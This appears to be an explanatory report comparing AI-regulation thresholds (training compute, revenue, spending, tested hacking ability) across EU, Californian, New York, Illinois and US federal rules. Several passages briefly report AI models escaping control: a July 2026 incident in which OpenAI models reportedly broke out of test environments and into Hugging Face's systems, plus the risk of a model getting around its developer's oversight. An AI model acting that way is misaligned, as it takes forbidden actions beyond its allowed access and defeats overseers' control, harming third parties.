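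If a distilled student is such a variant, its own compute total hardly matters. Yet the Commission also excludes the teacher's training from the count, and does not limit this to teachers that belong to someone else. The two passages are somewhat hard to reconcile, which leaves some doubt about how the rules treat a company that keeps its teacher off the European market and sells only the student, the case Zach Harned raised.

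New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, directly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the student cost more than $5 million. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The student in the example would cost only about $2 million to train, so the rule would have missed it. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed distilled models from the law. California's law does not mention them, so a student model counts as a frontier model there only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

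### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies adapt another company's model, and the EU holds that most of them should not take on a provider's duties. The Commission applies those duties only if a company's changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

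For Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third is roughly 1.3 × 10^25. A company would have to train the model on about five trillion more tokens to reach it. When the company cannot find out or estimate the original total, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is:

10^25 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

For other general-purpose models, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^23 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. A company that didn't know Llama's training compute would become responsible after using about a quarter as much compute as a company that did.

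The European Commission set the threshold as a fraction because training a large model on the same additional data takes more operations than training a small one. Companies that adapt large models would have reached a fixed number, such as the one in SB 1047's fine-tuning rule, more easily.

A company that passes the one-third mark on a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models, including testing. If the original model has no systemic risk, the company normally only has to document its own changes and the data used for them. But it has to track the combined training compute, because the Commission counts the compute used to train any parameters that a developer reuses. A company that started from DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and added 7 × 10^24 would pass the 10^25 threshold.

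Few companies reach a third, because fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the compute used in pre-training. The Commission described the rule as mainly preparation for the future.

The rule's weakness is that a small modification can greatly affect safety. Someone who downloads a model can use far less than a third of the original compute to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, or to restore knowledge that the developer left out. The European Commission's general principle could cover such a change, since it refers to systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary of the guidelines, states that companies that modify a model become providers only when they use more than a third of the original compute.

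The original provider probably remains responsible for smaller modifications. The Commission justified the one-third threshold by arguing that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Developers of open-weight models therefore have a reason to test what their models can do after someone has removed the safeguards.

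California's wording leaves a different gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold, so the model is a frontier model. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, and on a literal reading neither company qualifies. A regulator could argue that the first company's computing counts toward the second company's total. But that argument would also make a start-up a frontier developer if it lightly fine-tuned someone else's frontier model, which the legislature probably didn't intend.

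### Training, internal use or release

Some of the risks that concern regulators, such as a model being stolen or escaping control, can arise before the model goes on sale. The AI Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, but they cover the model's whole life, which, in the Commission's view, begins with the large pre-training run.

The European Commission considers a model to be placed on the market even if a company uses it only internally, as long as that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that checks insurance claims would be an example. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only to help build its next model.

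*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, set out four ways to read the Act as covering companies' internal use of their own models. It also examined the objections to these readings, the most complex of which was based on the Act's exception for scientific research and development. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported that the model with the broadest confirmed role in the incident was a research model used only inside the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argued that companies could not assume that such models were outside the Act.

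California's SB 53 explicitly covers a company's internal use of its models, which makes it clearer than the EU's law on this point, although it requires less testing. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. If it is also a large company, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The public report on a model is due when the company makes the model available to others.

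### Contesting the EU's presumption

A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute can argue that the model should not count as posing systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines on what the provider has to show are closer to Maldonado's reading than to Heim and Koessler's view that good safety results would be enough.

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can seek an exemption mainly by showing, with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model does not match the most advanced models of the time. The provider must supply the evidence, and the European Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The capability level that the model must stay below rises as the most advanced models improve. An efficient newcomer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations would find this hard, though a provider with a mediocre model trained on the same amount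 of compute might succeed.

The Commission leaves some room to argue that a leading model poses no systemic risk for other reasons, but it will not accept safeguards as one of them. A model that could help make a weapon still counts as posing systemic risk even if it refuses to help, and its provider can present the refusals only as part of its work to reduce that risk. A leading model with no dangerous abilities might be exempt, but the guidelines do not describe such a case. The provider must carry out all its duties while it waits for a decision, so it cannot postpone testing by objecting.

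### Revenue thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

Under SB 53, any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The affiliates matter because a laboratory with little revenue of its own may belong to a very large company.

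A smaller frontier developer only has to publish a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments and their results.

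New York's RAISE Act of 2025 originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum computing cost of $100 million, much as the final SB 1047 had done. Maldonado reports that the amendments of March 2026 replaced this test with California's language, and that the definition in Illinois's SB 315 also matches California's. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

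Replacing a cost minimum with a revenue minimum changes which companies are exempt. A rich company that trains a large model cheaply loses its exemption, while a company with little revenue becomes exempt however much it spends. Revenue also counts with a delay, so a company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 would not become a large developer until January 2027.

### Testing, disclosure and audits

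The laws differ more in what they require than in whom they cover.

| Law | Models | Company size | Duty on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose, presumed above 10^25 | No minimum | Must test, including with adversarial tests |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | From 10^26 | No minimum | Must assess and reduce risks |
| California, SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 | Strictest duties above $500 million | Must follow its own published framework and report results |
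| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California | Similar to California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Similar to California, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |

Only the EU directly orders developers to run evaluations. It has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026, and its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

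South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of a covered system throughout its life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government set the 10^26 figure by decree, so it can change the number without amending the statute.

California's law requires more than disclosure but does not prescribe any specific test. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the company must then follow it. The legal duty to test is therefore much weaker for a company with a vague framework than for one with a demanding framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with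 a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it keeps its promises. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

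The auditor checks compliance with the framework, and *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that this means holding companies to their own standards. An audit could reveal that a company skipped a biological weapons test it had promised, but it would be less useful if the company had promised only an easy test. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

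There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A test written into a 2025 statute might be too easy for a 2026 model, just as several of Anthropic's own tests have become too easy. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies. The EU's statute requires evaluation in general terms and leaves the methods to a code of practice, so testing is compulsory but the tests can change.

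### Regulating companies instead of models

A company threshold can serve as the main basis for regulation, as well as a way to exempt small firms. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the company should be the main target of regulation. The law would identify the few businesses at the frontier, for example by their spending on AI research and development, and regulate how they manage risk across all their work.

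Part of their argument for a company spending threshold is that training compute has become a less reliable sign of capability, as reasoning models and distillation illustrate. A spending threshold is also harder to avoid by reorganising one training run, and it lets a start-up be confident that it is exempt even if it trains one unusually large model. Many of the practices that matter are company-wide, such as how a company protects its models from theft, who can use an unreleased model, and whether staff can raise concerns. Bank supervisors similarly examine a whole bank, not only its individual loans.

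The Hugging Face incident supports the last point, since the trouble came from how a company ran its own research. A rule aimed at the company would also cover a distilled model that fell below 10^26 operations, if a covered company made it. SB 53 uses revenue to select companies, but the frameworks it requires apply only to models above the compute threshold.

Revenue is a poor measure for this purpose, because a laboratory can be rich without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 and had no product. Training a model with 10^26 operations would have cost a few per cent of that. Under SB 53, such a company would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, and it would have to publish basic facts about a model only if it released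 the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending measure deals with this problem, since a laboratory that trains frontier models has to pay for them whether or not it has customers, but it creates others. If the line were $1 billion a year, a retailer or carmaker could cross it with AI that recommends products or steers vehicles, so the law would still need a definition of general-purpose AI to leave them out. A small developer that copied a dangerous ability cheaply would stay below the line. Regulators would also have to decide which spending counts as AI research, and a company has more freedom in classifying salaries than in counting operations.

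Even a well-chosen company threshold does not determine which models to test. A large developer may produce dozens of models a year, including small ones for narrow jobs, and cannot give each the trials that Claude Mythos 5 received, so either lawmakers or the company must still choose. A company threshold works best for duties that do not depend on picking out one model, such as security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

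### The California report's comparison

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts published in June 2025, compared four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as training compute), the model's performance in tests, or its impact (such as its number of users). The report considered how early each could be known, how easily it could be measured, and whether outsiders could check it.

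The paper was sceptical of general measures of company size, because a company with few employees can build a very powerful model. It treated training compute as the most attractive cost measure, but one that worked best in combination with others.

SB 53 followed this advice only in part. It combined compute with company size, the kind of measure the experts trusted least, and left out test results and impact. The combination makes sense if the revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance. Revenue indicates what a company can afford, but it is almost no guide to how dangerous the company's models are.

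The legislature did adopt the experts' criteria for judging thresholds. It told California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can act on them.

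## 2025 to 2026: how many models the thresholds catch, and whether they should move

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, only a handful of models exceeded it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33, and training another had become much easier. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Since GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the centre could complete roughly 48 runs a month at the EU threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, and there are serious arguments both for raising it and for lowering it.

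### Counting models whose size is secret

Most of the 33 figures are estimates. Epoch AI took only one, for Inflection-2, directly from a developer's announcement. It rated nine as high-precision, usually because it knew the model's parameter count and the size of its training data. It rated 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and gave no number for eight of those ten.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. It fitted curves relating scores to training compute for models whose compute it knew, then used those curves to estimate compute for the others. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold. The method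 does not work for reasoning models, so OpenAI's o1 and o3 are on the list because of their abilities and the computing power OpenAI had available.

Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 but might be above it. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26. Grok 3 was estimated at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 had a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The list is more than a year old and omits models released since.

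Later counts will be harder to make because developers are disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, data set sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders need these figures to estimate training compute with either of the standard formulas. The European Commission is better placed because providers must notify it when they cross the threshold, but outside researchers cannot check whether every provider has done so.

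### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. It used Epoch AI's data set of notable models, covering releases from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning modelled how each year's new models would be spread across different amounts of training compute and counted how many fell above each threshold, rather than predicting individual releases.

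A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of models above 10^26 with a more detailed method. It first estimated the largest training run of each future year from hardware spending, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that of the largest much as it had been since 2010, and that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year. It also ran a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, and an aggressive one, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

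| Forecast | Training compute | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Above 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 (90% interval) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Above 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) |

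The two forecasts agree fairly well. Epoch AI's central figure roughly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030. This implies about 120 models at the end of 2028, which is in the upper half of Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts depend on the same data set, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Both also assume that past patterns continue. In Epoch AI's central case, the largest cluster of chips costs $200 billion by 2030. The first version of Epoch AI's forecast implied so much electricity use that the researchers lowered their assumptions about investment.

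Kumar and Manning chose 10^26 because the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule, used it to define the models it controlled. They cautioned readers to take the framework into account when interpreting the later years. The Trump administration abandoned the framework the following month.

A more lasting limit is that the data set does not include every model, as Stanford HAI points out, because Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Coverage is worst for models trained with far less compute than the largest. By 2028 a model trained with 10^25 operations could have used less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest, so the forecasts for that threshold may be too low.

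The thresholds also affect fewer companies than models, since the 33 models on the 2025 list came from 12 developers. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it as one model, much as the European Commission's guidelines would.

### A threshold that follows the largest training run

A relative threshold avoids the growing count by moving automatically. One version covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The threshold would then be:

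(5 × 10^26) / 10 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list with a numerical estimate, four are above this figure and two are right on it. The other 19, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, would be exempt. If a developer then completed a run of 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26.

Kumar and Manning expected this rule to catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, and a fixed threshold to catch a growing number each year. These are median forecasts, and the true numbers could be quite different. Epoch AI found that a typical year had seen only three notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. Its central estimate for 2030 was 11 such models, with projections ranging from three, if only one or two developers keep up the spending, to 56, if many do.

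The main drawback is that a model can drop out of scope without becoming any safer. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a record-setting model falls below a tenth of the new record after about 17 months, and other models drop out sooner. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. On Epoch AI's estimates, it would have left the category in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, even though anyone could still download it.

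Such a threshold could also be unpredictable. Before Grok 3, the largest estimate on the list was 5 × 10^25 operations, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the relative threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, half the EU's. Grok 3's release would have raised it about ninefold in a day. A developer planning a training run would have to guess how much compute its competitors' next models would use, and a regulator would need figures that those competitors no longer publish.

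A law could deal with part of this by using the relative threshold only to decide which models enter the category, and keeping them there until tests showed they were harmless. That would have kept Llama 3.1 covered, but it would not cover a new model that better methods had made more capable with the same amount of compute. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should be able to adjust even an automatic threshold as they learned more about which models were risky.

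### Reasons to lower the number and reasons to raise it

Better algorithms and data are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, because less compute now buys the same ability. Growth in the largest training runs pushes the other way if the aim is to cover only the leading models. The two aims soon lead to very different numbers. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and the largest run grows fivefold a year. After two years, a threshold meant to track the same ability should be:

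10^25 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A threshold meant to keep its distance from the largest run should be:

10^25 × 5^2 = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The second is 225 times the first. Someone who wants early warning from the most advanced models can accept the higher number, but anyone who worries that a particular ability is dangerous in any model that has it should want the lower one.

Yet Heim and Koessler argued that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. An ability may become less dangerous if society adapts, for example once companies have repaired the software flaws it could exploit. It may also become more dangerous if more people want to misuse AI or are able to. Evidence of either change has to come from outside the model, and nobody has yet measured society's defences well enough to calculate a threshold from them.

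Regulators may also learn that models they covered as a precaution are harmless. Heim and Koessler expected precautionary thresholds to rise for this reason. This argument applies to models that testers have examined, but not to newer models that use the same compute more efficiently.

The remaining argument for raising the threshold is that it would reduce the burden on companies and regulators. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and computing has become cheaper since. More start-ups and universities can therefore afford to train models above the threshold, although cheaper computing doesn't make a model of a given size more dangerous. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare these developers accepts more risk for society. Maldonado calls the cost of covering harmless models a "compliance tax" and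 adds that a category with hundreds of models no longer singles out exceptional ones.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that tells providers how to meet the AI Act's requirements. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said they had assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have to follow it. In the same statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, they publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10^26.

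On the 2025 figures, raising the threshold to 10^26 would have been going too far. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list were still within the range the experts had planned for. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only Grok 3, perhaps Claude Opus 4, and possibly some of the eight models without an estimate, from four companies at most. If Epoch AI's central projection is right, the same threshold would cover about 30 models by the start of 2027, so the case for it has become stronger.

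The code also reduces the work per model. If a provider has shown that its most capable model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller versions, those versions require little extra work. A large number of covered models is therefore less worrying for a company with a family of models, but this does not help a newcomer with only one.

Regulators have limited staff as well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people shortly before the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The drafters of the code had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. If a unit of that size had to oversee hundreds of models, it would still have to choose which ones to focus on, and its choice would be less public than a threshold in law.

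### Who can change the EU number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. Under the article, the Commission "shall" do this when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

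This wording leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the aim is to cover a fixed level of ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising it as those models grow. Heim and Koessler found the reference to hardware ambiguous, because more efficient chips affect how many developers can reach the threshold, not what a model above it can do. They also noted that the provision leaves out new knowledge about risk and changes in society's defences.

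Most of the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. In January 2025, France asked for an update before the rules began to apply that August, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July Germany had joined France, and that both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms. France's Mistral was the only EU-based company on Epoch AI's list, with two models estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both.

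The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had still not committed to one in April 2026, and described the matter as a test of how the EU would balance adaptable rules against predictable ones. In July the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the European Commission's consolidated text keeps the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission has announced no change since.

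The code's drafters had suggested other remedies that would leave the threshold unchanged. The Commission could give providers a fast way to contest the presumption, use measures other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the rules only against risks specific to the most capable models. A fast decision matters a great deal to a small company, because it must carry out all its duties while it waits.

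### Who can change the American numbers

No US federal law in force grants an equivalent power. Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, and Heim and Koessler recommended checking them at least every couple of months. President Trump revoked the order before anyone had changed the general threshold of 10^26.

Only California's legislature can change SB 53's definitions in response to the Department of Technology's annual review, and in early December 2026 the threshold was still 10^26 operations of training compute. New York and Illinois have put the same threshold in their own laws, so a change in California would not automatically apply there. Maldonado warns that the various definitions may diverge further.

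Congress could replace this patchwork with one definition, but the main proposal so far, a bipartisan House draft called the Great American AI Act, uses the same threshold as California. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, write and regularly update a definition in consultation with companies. An agency could act faster than a legislature, but the European Commission has had a similar power since 2024 and has not yet used it to change its threshold.

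## 2026: thresholds based on tested capability or on named companies

In 2026 the US government began to use alternatives to compute thresholds. An executive order in June selected models by how well they could hack, and an agreement in September applied to six named companies. Congress considered bills that combined compute with company spending, and OpenAI proposed a measure of general ability. The interest in alternatives was partly a response to one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

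### The influence of Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could repair their own software first.

The clearest evidence that the model influenced lawmakers comes from Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), she wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to join Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in supporting a federal AI law that would override state laws. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support such a law. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, became the basis for the FRONTIER Act.

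The evidence is more circumstantial for Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The order doesn't mention Anthropic or Mythos, but hacking is the only model ability it directs officials to test, and its plan to give "trusted partners" first access to models with that ability closely resembles what Anthropic had just done.

By autumn, lawmakers were reacting to other events. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". That describes the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's models. Mythos Preview probably helps explain why the first federal measures of 2026 concentrated on hacking, but it explains much less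 about the bills that followed in November and December.

### Executive Order 14409: a classified test of hacking ability

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to choose the score, or other threshold, at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, decides whether a model has reached that threshold. The director must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

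The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development will be covered. If it will be, the developer can give officials up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public can use the model. Under this framework, officials could have examined Mythos Preview before any of Anthropic's selected organisations received it.

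Designation leads only to this offer of early access and requires no safeguards. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval for new models.

In practice, the administration has been less hands-off. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Developers may therefore feel more pressure to cooperate than the word "voluntary" suggests.

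### What a hacking test catches and what it misses

The order's approach has the advantage of measuring a dangerous ability directly, whatever the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 share the same pre-training, but K3 was much worse at hacking. A hacking threshold could separate them, whereas a compute threshold might not. A hacking threshold could also cover a small distilled model that hacks well and exempt a huge one that hacks badly.

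Hacking is easier to test in this way than biology. A program can check whether an attack worked, whereas Anthropic's biological trials depended on specialists. A government could afford to run an automated hacking test on many models, but trials like Anthropic's on only a few.

The obvious disadvantage is that the order leaves out every other danger. It would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. A developer could also stay below a hacking threshold by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, as Moonshot partly did, without making the model any less useful to someone planning a biological attack.

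Because the test is classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether a model will be covered, which it could do with a compute threshold. But secrecy makes the test harder to prepare for than a public benchmark.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with military cybersecurity, and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the federal standards agency to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the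 order sets none.

Independent assessors could catch errors in the test, though they would add some delay. Developers and the public would still not know where the threshold is, because the assessors would be working with classified material. The government could reduce this problem by publishing a general description of the abilities it considers dangerous and keeping only the test questions secret.

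Timing is another weakness. The Congressional Research Service warned that thirty days might not be long enough to identify the risks, although that is roughly 21 working days, about twice as long as METR had to examine Claude Mythos 5.1. Unlike a compute threshold, a hacking test gives a result only after at least some training, by which time the model may already be worth stealing.

The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Foreign developers have the least reason to volunteer. The government can test their open-weight models after release, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but that is too late for anyone to start repairs before the model is public.

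### The White House accord: six named companies

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. (SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models.) The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On December 3 the White House published deadlines, which it had agreed with the companies at a meeting of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

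By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026).

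Listing the covered companies by name is the simplest way to set the scope. Nobody has to count training operations, define generality or decide whether to group a distilled model with its teacher model. A listed company also cannot avoid coverage by splitting up a training run or reducing its reported revenue.

But this list is based on who agreed to sign, not on whose models are most dangerous. It includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, and omits Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations had 12 developers, twice as many as signed the accord. A new company with a dangerous model would not be covered until someone invited it and it accepted.

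Naming companies can still let a government start quickly, because it doesn't have to wait for a legislature. Audit quality will then depend on what the companies ask their auditors to examine. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined any models.

### The FRONTIER Act: compute, revenue and spending

Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act in the House of Representatives on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a foundation model the same way California's law does. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the compute threshold as 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

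The bill then divides developers into three tiers by size. Companies in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

| Tier | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model it releases and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year |
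| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether it controls its risks well enough |

The amounts are totals for the previous 36 months and include the company's affiliates. They are recalculated on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company moves up sooner than it would in California, where the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that began spending $400 million a month on AI development would pass $1 billion within three months.

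The bill's spending test avoids some of the objections to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their spending on AI. A retailer or carmaker with a large AI budget would be exempt unless it also trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill also counts spending regardless of how a company accounts for it. There could still be arguments about which salaries are "attributable to" AI development.

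The July bill only partly solves the problem of a rich laboratory without revenue. The Great American AI Act would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The July bill has no minimum revenue for the lowest tier, so a company such as Safe Superintelligence would have to report safety incidents if it trained a large enough model. But the higher tiers cover only companies that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not need a safety framework or an audit. The higher tiers would cover that laboratory if meeting either threshold were enough.

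The most important limit is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and would have to take account of better algorithms and try to cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk. Those instructions conflict with the limit, because better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If models below the threshold gained dangerous abilities, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to act.

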